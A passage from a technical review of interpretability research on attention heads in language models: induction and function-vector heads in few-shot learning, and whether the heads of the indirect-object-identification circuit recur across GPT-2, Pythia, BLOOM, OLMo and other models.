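When Crosbie and Shutova removed 1% of heads, the largest drop in accuracy was 31.6 percentage points, for Llama on the letter task. That is about three-quarters of the model's margin over guessing, whereas removing random heads lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The effect was much smaller on the word task until they removed 3% of heads.

They also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of its heads cut this gain by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On sentiment classification, removing the top heads cut the gain by 113%, so the examples made the model slightly less accurate. On hate-speech detection, Llama showed no clear difference between removing the top heads and removing random ones.

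Blocking the pattern caused most of the damage that removing the heads did in Llama, and usually caused more damage than removing them in InternLM2. This suggests the heads matter because of where they attend. However, blocking some tokens increases a head's attention to the others, which could explain the extra damage in InternLM2. Crosbie and Shutova also don't report blocking the same tokens in random heads. The blocked tokens include the labels, so the experiment would also disable any other mechanism in these heads that reads them.

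Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, rebuilt these tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and scored the two classes separately. With ten examples, removing the top 3% of heads lowered recall by 75 to 77 points on letter sequences with a pattern, but raised it by 15 to 38 points on those without one. The ablation therefore also biased the model towards "Bar". Some of its outputs were broken, which Crosbie and Shutova's scoring would not reveal because it only compares the probabilities of the allowed labels. In Qwen2.5-7B, recall on the sequences without a pattern fell instead.

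### Function-vector heads

Function-vector (FV) heads may matter more than induction heads for few-shot learning. They produce a function vector, an internal signal that represents a task, such as "give the opposite", rather than a particular answer. Researchers find FV heads by intervention instead of by attention pattern.

Suppose the prompt is "hot: cold, big: small, fast:". Shuffling the answers gives "hot: small, big: cold, fast:", which no longer demonstrates the task, and the model gives "slow" a probability of 10%. A researcher then replaces one head's output with its average over intact antonym prompts. If the probability of "slow" rises to 30%, the head's score on this prompt is 0.20:

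FV score = P(right answer, head's output replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

Adding up the outputs of several FV heads gives a vector that can make a model do the task without examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) extracted such a vector from 29 heads of Gemma 2-2B for the abstract pattern ABA. When the prompt had no examples, inserting this vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, while inserting random vectors of the same size gave 0.5%.

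*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, compares induction heads and FV heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But in most models, the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for FV score. Removing many of the top heads by one score therefore also removes heads that rank high on the other.

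To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt skipped heads in the top 2% by FV score when ablating induction heads, and heads in the top 2% by induction score when ablating FV heads. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of heads and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks that they had not used to compute the FV scores.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing FV heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still reduced accuracy severely. The two types had similar effects only in the smallest model.

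The comparison isn't entirely even because an FV score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, although on different tasks from those in the comparison, while an induction score measures attention on random tokens. We would expect heads selected for their effects to matter more than heads selected for their attention, so some of the gap may come from how Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads, in addition to any difference between the mechanisms.

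Even heads selected by their effect can do different things. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the labels in the examples and found that some of them push the model away from the correct answer, much as negative name-movers do in IOI.

### Why do the results disagree?

The choice of metric explains most of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues. In Yin and Steinhardt's models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the in-context learning score more than removing FV heads did, although FV heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three models of about 3 billion parameters. As the text got longer, the increase in prediction error from removing FV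 heads soon levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing.

The metric can't explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, because they also measured few-shot accuracy. They did not exclude FV heads, so some of the effect they attributed to induction heads may have come from heads that do both. But exclusion matters only if it changes which heads are removed. In the seven models where the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of FV heads don't overlap, the top 1% of induction heads is the same with or without exclusion. Crosbie and Shutova saw large drops after removing just 1%. Overlap could explain those drops only if Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B have heads near the top of both rankings, which neither study tested.

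The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the right answer is always one of a few labels that appear repeatedly in the prompt, so a head can help by finding a similar example and copying its label. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as finding antonyms, the answer usually isn't in the prompt. Running the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks with FV heads excluded would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks.

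How much a model relies on induction heads for few-shot performance also depends on how it was built. Kapl and colleagues trained their three models on the same text in the same order. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. FV heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three. But removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The looped model's strongest heads had induction scores close to the ordinary model's, so models with similar scores can rely on these heads to different degrees.

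### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Part of the disagreement may come from using the name "induction head" for several mechanisms. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

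To tell the two kinds of head apart, Feucht and colleagues used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which Llama splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. They took each head's output just before "waxwing" would reappear, inserted it into a prompt with no repetition, and measured whether the probability of "ax" rose once the model had read "w". If it rose, the head's output must have carried information about more than the next token. For token heads, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the next token.

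The two types also attend to different tokens. When "windowpane" is about to reappear, token heads attend to its first token, "window", while concept heads attend to its last, "ane". An ordinary induction score measures attention to the next token, so it mostly finds token heads. In Llama-2-7b, next-token attention correlated with the token copying score at 0.63. Some concept heads had next-token scores of up to 0.20, which would be low for an induction head. The top heads of the two types overlap little, although head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b attends to both positions.

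Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated each type while the models completed lists of words:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

The table shows results for Llama-2-7b. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b gave a less clear result. Neither ablation did much harm to the copying of English words, because either route can copy them. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

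Concept heads are also distinct from FV heads, although in each Llama model the same head ranks first in both categories. Feucht and colleagues showed the difference by inserting heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another with different languages. Concept heads changed which word Llama-2-7b translated but not the output language, and FV heads did the reverse. The model apparently needs FV heads to identify the task and concept heads to supply the word's meaning, and removing either type damages translation.

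This helps explain why ablating induction heads can break copying but leave many few-shot tasks almost intact. It also means that a search based on the ordinary induction score will miss many of the heads that transfer meaning. Olsson and colleagues' translation head, which has a high prefix-matching score, may be one of the exceptions that both copy and transfer meaning.

### Changing how much a model learns to copy

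Ablating heads in a trained model can't show whether the model needed induction heads during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads in Pythia models appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while FV heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads began with high induction scores that later fell, but no heads changed from FV to induction. They speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the FV mechanism.

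Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by reducing the reward for copying. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they left out the loss on every token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the context, which was 31.7% of all tokens. At the end of training, this model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at copying random sequences. The drop wasn't due to the number of tokens left out, because a model trained without the loss on the same number of random tokens copied with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 13.3% for the model trained without the loss on repeated pairs.

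Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying it, such as naming a country's capital. In some of these tasks, the answer can still appear in an example by chance, so they also ran a version that prevented this:

| Examples | Ordinary training | Copying loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| May contain the answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Never contain the answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

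The model that learned less copying did about as well as the ordinary model in the first version and better in the second, so some of the ordinary model's success came from copying answers out of the examples. FV heads still developed in the model that learned less copying, and they still mattered for its performance. But that model also kept some weak induction heads, so a small amount of induction may be enough for FV heads to start developing. Both models got most of the questions wrong, and the main comparison used one training run of each.

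The experiment also suggests that the jump in the in-context learning score early in training, which Olsson and colleagues took as a sign of general in-context learning, mostly reflects copying. Şahin and colleagues found the same jump in the ordinary model. When they computed the score only at tokens that copying couldn't predict, the jump disappeared and the two models had statistically indistinguishable scores.

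Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead added training on copying. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, either on natural text alone or with short random sequences mixed in. Each sequence was followed by an exact copy, a reversed copy, or one of the two at random. They used the same training compute for all models of the same size. The added copying data didn't consistently improve few-shot performance, and at 1 billion parameters the model trained on natural text alone was clearly the best at simple tasks such as capitalising a word.

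Sabry and Belz also removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. The table shows the percentage change in performance on the simple tasks. In each pair, the first figure is for induction heads and the second for the same number of random heads.

| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
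| Exact copies added | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| Reversed copies added | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| Both added | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At every model size, removing induction heads did the most damage to the model trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that extra training on copying makes induction activity more visible without making the model depend on it more.

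The controls make this less certain. Removing random heads improved one of the smallest models by 17%, so differences of several points may be noise. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between induction and random heads was larger with exact copies added (14.1 points) than with natural text alone (10.4). At 1 billion, induction scores peaked earlier and higher in the model trained on natural text alone, so adding copies had not strengthened the induction pattern at that size.

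The ablation may also have removed the wrong heads. Sabry and Belz's rule selects the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, which means one head per layer in models with so few heads. In the smallest natural-text model, only 3 of the 12 heads selected this way had a positive induction score. If the ablation used the same selection, most of the heads it removed from that model were not induction heads.

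## Have the heads of the IOI circuit been found with the same roles in other models?

The IOI circuit is a harder test of matching than induction, because most of its heads work by influencing other heads. In 2023 and 2024, researchers traced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, several Pythia models, the multilingual model BLOOM-560M and a Chinese model. In each they found most of the classes of head that Wang and colleagues described. The researchers all chose heads by causal effect, using path patching, and then used attention patterns and copying scores to classify them. A search by pattern starts with the attention patterns instead, so the agreement among these results isn't automatically evidence for that method.

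### GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads and preferred the right name in all 1,000 of their IOI sentences. They worked backwards from the output in three rounds of path patching:

1. Patching each head's direct route to the logits picked out a large group of name-movers, including 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. The more these heads attend to a name, the more strongly their output points towards it.
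2. Patching into the name-movers' queries picked out three S-inhibition heads: 12.3, 13.4 and a third that the paper gives as 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others.
3. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values picked out induction and duplicate-token heads, whose patterns the researchers confirmed on repeated random tokens.

They describe no separate tests for previous-token or backup heads, so the evidence covers five of the seven classes.

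Colored Objects, a second task, is a stronger test of the S-inhibition heads. Its prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. It uses mostly the same heads as for IOI (25 of the 32 most important), but the three S-inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and give no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 81.5%. Including a fourth head, 19.1, raised it to 93.7%.

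Some of that gain could come from head 12.3, which also writes directly to the output. But the name-movers' attention to the wrong colours also fell, by 8.7% on average, as we would expect if the S-inhibition heads steer that attention. The strongest kind of match requires this kind of evidence about a connection between heads.

### Pythia models through training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether a circuit survives further training. EleutherAI published 154 snapshots of each Pythia model, covering 300 billion tokens of training. Tigges and colleagues followed IOI in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 70 sentences, and also examined three other tasks, such as completing a date range with a later year. A head had to pass both a causal test and a further test to count as a member of a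 class:

| Class | Causal test | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | Direct effect on the logits | Copying score above 10% |
| Copy-suppression | Direct effect on the logits | Suppression explains more than 10% of the head's effect |
| S-inhibition | Effect through the name-movers | Removing its position signal lowers the logit difference and shifts the name-movers' attention from "Mary" to "John" |
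| Induction or duplicate-token | Effect through the S-inhibition heads | Above-average pattern score, then a check of the attention map by eye |

A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier word that the model is already inclined to predict, and lowers that word's score. To measure this, the researchers ablated everything a head does except suppression and compared the result with ablating the whole head:

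share explained = 1 − (change with only suppression kept ÷ change with the whole head ablated)

The change is the distance between the model's predictions before and after the ablation. If ablating the whole head changes the predictions by 0.10 and ablating everything but its suppression changes them by 0.07, suppression accounts for the other 0.03, or 30% of the head's effect.

Tigges and colleagues then calculated how much of each step in the circuit came from heads of the expected classes:

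share of the step = effect of heads in the expected classes ÷ effect of all heads that could contribute

The share was above 70% for the last step, in which name-movers and copy-suppression heads act on the logits, and generally above 50% for the two earlier steps. The shares stayed fairly level through training in every model size tested.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm persists even when different heads carry it out. A list of name-movers can therefore become wrong as a single model trains, and there is even less reason to expect it to apply to another model.

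Larger models also tended to have larger IOI circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the number of components in the circuit. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads share each role as models grow. But the Pythia models all have similar architectures and the same training data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between model families.

### One inhibition head and one name-mover in Pythia-160M

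In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how heads pass signals to each other. They split each head's OV matrix into parts that each write along a single direction in the residual stream, which gives 64 parts per head in GPT-2 small. Deleting one part of an S-inhibition head in that model usually reduced the gap between name-mover 9.9's attention to "Mary" and its attention to the first "John" by 7% to 14%, so most of the signal seems to travel along very few directions.

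They then used path patching on Pythia-160M and found evidence that one S-inhibition head, 6.6, acts on one name-mover head, 9.5. Head 6.6 sends its signal mainly through one part. Adding this part to the head in earlier training snapshots strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. This supports giving 6.6 the S-inhibition role.

The next connection back, from induction head 4.11 to 6.6, is less certain because the evidence for it comes only from comparing weights. What 4.11 writes closely matches what the important part of 6.6 reads. Merullo and colleagues leave the rest of the circuit for future work.

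Venkatesh later ranked the heads of Pythia-160M by ablating each in turn. The head whose removal damaged IOI most was in layer 8, so it was neither 6.6 nor 9.5. Ordinary ablation measures a head's effect through every route, so it needn't agree with path patching. But the ranking also used only 20 sentences, so a small average effect could easily be noise, and the model's logit difference was just 0.29 before ablation. Venkatesh also found no working induction in this model, although Richard Zhe Wang eliminated 60% of its induction gain by removing five heads. The path-patching result therefore seems more reliable, though a replication would make it more convincing.

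### BLOOM and a Chinese model

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared IOI in English and Chinese. BLOOM-560M gets 100% of the English sentences right and 95% of the Chinese ones. The researchers counted how often each head made a large contribution over 50 sentences. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English task about verb tenses. BLOOM apparently uses mostly the same heads for IOI in both languages.

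Zhang and colleagues used path patching and then Wang and colleagues' tests to find out what the heads do. The tests included the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction scores on random tokens. The classes of heads they found matched those in GPT-2 small.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar circuit in CPM-distilled, a separate model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small but trained on Chinese. They found it even though CPM-distilled is much worse at IOI, ranking the right name above the other name 84.5% of the time and giving it as its top answer only 57.5% of the time. Its heads 8.9 and 9.10 copy the right name, while 11.7 copies both names. When the researchers ablated S-inhibition head 7.0, the name-movers stopped favouring the right name and promoted both.

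They do not mention ablating other heads in layer 7 for comparison. But general damage would probably have weakened the copying itself. The name-movers still copied names and only stopped selecting between them, which is what we would expect from losing an S-inhibition head.

These studies name individual heads in only three models, and the table lists those heads. A dash means that the study names none.

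| Model | Name-movers | Heads that suppress a name | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 | 19.1 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 or 13.14 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.5 | – | 6.6 |
| CPM-distilled | 8.9, 9.10, 11.7 | 11.2 | 7.0 |

These counts are minimums, because path patching gives every head some effect and each study counts only the heads above its own cut-off. GPT-2 medium, for example, had so many name-movers that Merullo and colleagues tried several subsets when tracing what influences them, though the choice of subset made little difference.

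### The class that changed

The negative name-movers in GPT-2 small have only a partial match in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, they attend mostly to "Mary", the right answer, and lower its score. Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium also lowers the score of whatever it attends to, but it attends only to the second "John", so it helps the model answer correctly. It has the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head in the model.

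Tigges and colleagues found the same reversal in Pythia, where copy-suppression heads lower the score of the wrong name. Both names are already likely predictions when these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. Head 11.2 in the Chinese model also lowers the score of the repeated name.

These heads also get their information from different sources in different models. The negative name-movers in GPT-2 small rely on the S-inhibition heads, but the copy-suppression heads in Pythia do not. In the Chinese model, head 11.2 reads directly from the duplicate-token heads. In GPT-2 medium, the heads that most influence where head 19.1 attends (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9) mostly differ from the ones that steer the name-movers.

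Attention patterns and simple ablation could easily lead to head 19.1 being misclassified as an S-inhibition head. Like those heads, it attends from the last token to the second "John", and removing it should lower the logit difference. Path patching distinguishes them because 19.1 acts directly on the output, while S-inhibition heads act mainly through the name-movers.

### Duplicate-token heads

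There is little causal evidence for duplicate-token heads outside GPT-2 small. The clearest example is head 6.4 in GPT-2 medium, which Merullo and colleagues found by path patching on Colored Objects. They report that the duplicate-token and induction heads for that task overlap heavily with those for IOI. Zhang and colleagues found duplicate-token heads in BLOOM and the Chinese model by path patching, then checked their attention on random tokens. Tigges and colleagues found them in the larger Pythia models but not in Pythia-160M. This fits with *Talking Heads*, where the head that feeds 6.6 is an induction head. But Tigges and colleagues combine duplicate-token and induction heads in a single share, so a high value could come almost entirely from induction heads. None of these studies describes removing only the duplicate-token heads and comparing the damage with a matched random control.

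In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues tested the role much more directly in GPT-2 small. They found that duplicate-token head 3.0 sends a signal to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two parts of its OV matrix. Adding or removing this signal at one of the names, just before the S-inhibition heads read it, changed which name the name-mover avoided. Signals from random heads did not have this effect. Repeating the experiment on head 6.4 of GPT-2 medium would be a good test of whether the role carries over.

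Heads that respond mainly to repeated names, like 0.10 in GPT-2 small, could also fail the random-token check and go unlabelled in other models.

### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in its field, but these replications often find the circuit again in GPT-2 small. *CircuitKIT* itself uses GPT-2 small to compare the heads found by six algorithms with Wang and colleagues' head classes, partly because all six algorithms fit comfortably in memory at that model size.

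The evidence for the newer model families is much less complete. Venkatesh ranked heads in Qwen2.5 models but did not assign them to classes. The critical first-layer units in the two larger models can't be name-movers of the kind in GPT-2 small, because there are no earlier heads to influence where they attend. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most important unit is in layer 23, the last layer, where a name-mover would be plausible. Removing it changed the logit difference from 0.389 to −0.146, so the model favoured the wrong name. But identifying a name-mover among the unit's seven query heads would require testing where each one attends and what it copies. Zhang and colleagues also studied Qwen2-0.5B, but only on verb tenses.

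For Gemma, the closest result comes from a different task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used path patching to find the heads that Gemma-2-2B uses to track objects. One of the circuits did better on its own than the full model, which suggests that some heads outside it suppress the right answer, much as negative name-movers do. This comparison covers one class of heads in the IOI circuit and is inferred from the difference in performance.

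In Llama models, Elhelo and Geva found three heads that can copy names, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found one that attends to the names in IOI. Neither result shows that these heads have a name mover's connections. The good agreement therefore comes almost entirely from older and fairly small models.

### Does starting from causal effect explain the agreement?

The studies of GPT-2 medium, Pythia, BLOOM and the Chinese model provide evidence about how often heads with the effect have the expected attention pattern. They don't count heads that attend to names but contribute nothing to the answer. A search by pattern depends on how often heads with the pattern have the effect, and that relationship is much weaker for the name-movers in GPT-2 small.

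Selecting heads by their effect doesn't guarantee agreement with the original circuit, however. In Pythia, path patching also found influential heads that fit none of the known classes. These account for up to 30% of the last step and sometimes close to half of the earlier ones. The helpful suppression heads are another departure from the original circuit that the method revealed.

Some of the tests for membership were also lenient. Wang and colleagues report that the average head in GPT-2 small copied names less than 20% of the time, so an ordinary head might pass the 10% threshold that Tigges and colleagues used. Their requirement of an above-average induction or duplicate-token score was also easy to meet, although they inspected those heads by eye as well. Stricter thresholds would probably lower the shares.

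The four papers are also not fully independent. They share several authors, and all follow Wang and colleagues' order of steps, which makes it easier to find a circuit with the same stages. They may also have missed some matching heads, because a backup name-mover has little effect until someone removes the heads it backs up.

These studies support the claim that several models solve IOI in broadly the same way, and that most of the heads responsible behave as expected from Wang and colleagues' classes. They are much weaker evidence that a search starting from attention patterns is reliable. Xu started from patterns in three models of about a billion parameters and found no single pattern that identified the IOI circuit in all three.

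## What happened when the same scores were run on three billion-parameter models?

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns rather than their causal effects. Xu scored heads in three models for the patterns of the IOI circuit, then removed the highest-scoring heads and measured how much performance fell. This is the most direct test so far of whether a head with a similar attention pattern to its counterpart also does the same job. Removing the candidates did little or no harm in about half of the cases, and the most important class of head was different in each model.

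### Four kinds of candidate in three models

Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on 500 IOI sentences, using only words that are a single token in all three models. With every head intact, each model scores the right name above the wrong one at least 99.6% of the time, with a mean logit difference between 3.64 and 4.00. Top-1 accuracy varies more, from 90.4% in Pythia and 87.8% in OLMo to 58.6% in OLMoE, which often predicts a function word or a punctuation mark instead of a name.

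The previous-token and induction candidates are the sets from Xu's induction experiments. Xu chose the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates by where each head attends from the last token of the IOI sentence. A name-mover candidate attends more to "Mary" than to either mention of "John". An S-inhibition candidate gives one mention of "John" at least 10% of its attention, and at least twice as much as it gives "Mary". Xu kept the five highest-ranked heads of each of these two kinds.

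The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu removed all the candidate heads of one kind. For some entries, Xu also removed random draws of other heads from the same layers, and the brackets give the average and standard deviation of the change over ten draws.

| Candidates removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (8, 9 and 8 heads) | −82 | +6 | +26 |
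| Induction (3, 3 and 4 heads) | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover (5 heads) | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition (5 heads) | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Xu does not tally these twelve results. Sorting them takes some judgement, but a reasonable count is four clear effects, two partial ones, and six with no effect or an improvement:

- **Clear:** previous-token and S-inhibition heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo, and name-movers in OLMoE.
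- **Partial:** name-movers in OLMo, whose removal did less than one standard deviation more damage than removing random heads, and S-inhibition heads in OLMoE, which affect the logit difference but not accuracy.
- **None or an improvement:** induction heads in all three models, previous-token heads in OLMo and OLMoE, and name-movers in Pythia.

No kind of candidate has a clear effect in all three models. S-inhibition heads come closest, with two.

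Xu also reports the ratio of the candidates' effect to that of random heads, but some of these ratios are misleading. The ratio for OLMo's S-inhibition heads was at first "infinite", because the only random draw raised accuracy by five points. Over ten draws, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the ratio fell to 4.8. The ratio of 34 for OLMoE's name-movers comes from dividing by an average random effect of about half a point, when individual draws varied by five points either way. The candidates' effect was 3.4 standard deviations beyond the random average, which is more informative than the ratio. Xu also lists an infinite ratio for Pythia's previous-token heads, but ran no ten-draw control for previous-token or induction heads on IOI.

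### Previous-token heads that matter without induction heads

In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads contribute to IOI by supplying the keys of induction heads. Pythia 1B seems to work differently. Removing its eight previous-token heads lowers IOI accuracy from 90% to about 8%, while removing its three induction heads lowers it by only one point. Those three heads do account for most of the model's performance on Xu's artificial induction task. If the previous-token heads mattered for IOI because they feed induction heads, removing the induction heads should also have lowered accuracy sharply.

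The previous-token heads in Pythia probably have some other role in IOI besides providing input to induction heads. Duplicate-token heads might make up for the missing induction heads, but they should then also make up for induction heads that are present and have lost their input, so this wouldn't explain the 82-point drop.

General damage is an unlikely explanation either way, since Pythia's accuracy stayed at 99.6% when Xu removed the same eight heads while it completed date ranges. It is unclear what the heads do instead. Xu reports only top-1 accuracy for the ablation on the name task, so Pythia may have predicted the wrong one of the two names or stopped predicting names at all. At the final "to", a previous-token head attends to "drink", which could help the model predict that a recipient comes next. Path patching from these heads to later ones could settle this, but the study doesn't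 include it.

The 26-point improvement in OLMoE shows why the choice of measure matters. The intact model already prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.6% of sentences, so better choices between the names could add at most 0.4 points. Nearly all of the improvement must come from sentences where the intact model's top prediction was not a name. Removing the previous-token heads made OLMoE more likely to answer with a name, but this gives very little evidence about how it chooses the right one.

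### Do the name-movers and S-inhibition heads have their original roles?

Pythia has the clearest name-mover patterns of the three models. Its head 13.1 attends to "Mary" about 20 times as strongly as to either mention of "John", while the highest ratios in OLMo and OLMoE are 4.3 and 7.7. But removing the name-mover candidates lowered accuracy in OLMo and OLMoE and not in Pythia, so a sharper pattern did not indicate a larger effect.

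Xu suggests that the answer is already in Pythia's residual stream by the time the name-mover candidates act, so they read it without contributing to it. This is hard to reconcile with another of Xu's results. Removing the S-inhibition candidates alone leaves accuracy at about 57%, but removing the name-mover candidates as well lowers it to 37.6% and changes the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name gets a slightly higher logit. The name-mover candidates apparently do contribute, but the model can do the task without them as long as the five S-inhibition candidates are in place. Xu reports no random control for removing all ten heads, so some of the extra damage may not be specific to them.

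The screen may also have mixed heads with opposite effects, because it measures only attention and so passes both heads that copy "Mary" and heads that suppress that name. Tigges and colleagues, who also tested for copying, found working name-movers in Pythia models both smaller and larger than Pythia 1B, so Pythia 1B probably has some too. It is more likely that some of Xu's five candidates are not name-movers, or that some of the real name-movers are not among the five.

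The S-inhibition results have a similar problem. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads work by steering name-movers, so they have to be in earlier layers. But three of OLMoE's five S-inhibition candidates are in layer 13, and all five of its name-mover candidates are in layers 9 to 12. In OLMo, the top S-inhibition candidate, 13.3, comes before only one of the five name-mover candidates, and the same is true of Pythia's top candidate, 12.1. These heads could steer name-movers that the screen missed, or they could act directly on the output by lowering the score of "John", as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. Xu describes OLMo's candidates as reducing the wrong name's logit, which is a different causal role from the one Wang and colleagues gave S-inhibition heads.

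Other evidence suggests that S-inhibition heads can matter more than name-movers. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) follows IOI through 15 training runs from two model families and reports that S-inhibition heads eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as name-movers do.

### Effects on the margin but not on accuracy

Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition candidates reduces the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, while accuracy rises by 0.6 points. A search that measured only accuracy would have missed these heads. Xu found a similar effect when OLMo completed date ranges, where removing five candidates lowered the logit difference by 1.98 but accuracy by only 0.6 points.

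Xu infers from the OLMoE result that the model's name-movers determine which word it ranks first and its S-inhibition heads determine the margin. The evidence for this division is incomplete. Xu gives no logit difference for the ablation of the name-movers, which may well reduce the margin too. The 18 points of accuracy lost in that ablation could come from function words outranking "Mary", which might leave the choice between the names unaffected. Xu also says that "Mary" remains the top prediction on nearly every prompt when the S-inhibition heads are ablated, but it is the top prediction on only 58.6% of prompts before any ablation.

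Xu also doesn't report how ablating random heads changes the logit difference, so it is unclear how much of the smaller margin is specific to these heads. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 points, more than ablating the candidates did.

### Three more tasks

Xu repeated the procedure on three other tasks, each with its own screen for five task-specific candidates:

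- **Greater-than:** the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and is right if it gives a two-digit number above 32. Candidates attend from the last token to "32". All three models score 99.6%.
- **Successor:** the model reads five consecutive items, such as days or numbers, and predicts the next one. Candidates attend from the last item to itself. Accuracy is between 76% and 81%.
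- **Variable binding:** the model reads where two people live and must recall the city of one of them. Candidates attend from the last token to the right city. Accuracy is 49.0% in Pythia, 79.0% in OLMo and 91.0% in OLMoE.

The next table covers Xu's 12 combinations of task and model. For each one, it gives the set of heads that Xu treats as most important and the change in accuracy when that set is removed.

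| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task-specific, −69 | Task-specific, −1 (logit difference −2.0) | Previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | Task-specific, −38 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task-specific, +37 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

The strongest result is for the greater-than task in Pythia, where removing the five candidate heads lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing randomly drawn heads made no noticeable difference in any of ten draws. The same screen found five heads in OLMo, including all three of its induction heads, but removing them hardly affected accuracy. Two models with identical scores on a task can therefore depend to very different degrees on heads with the same attention pattern.

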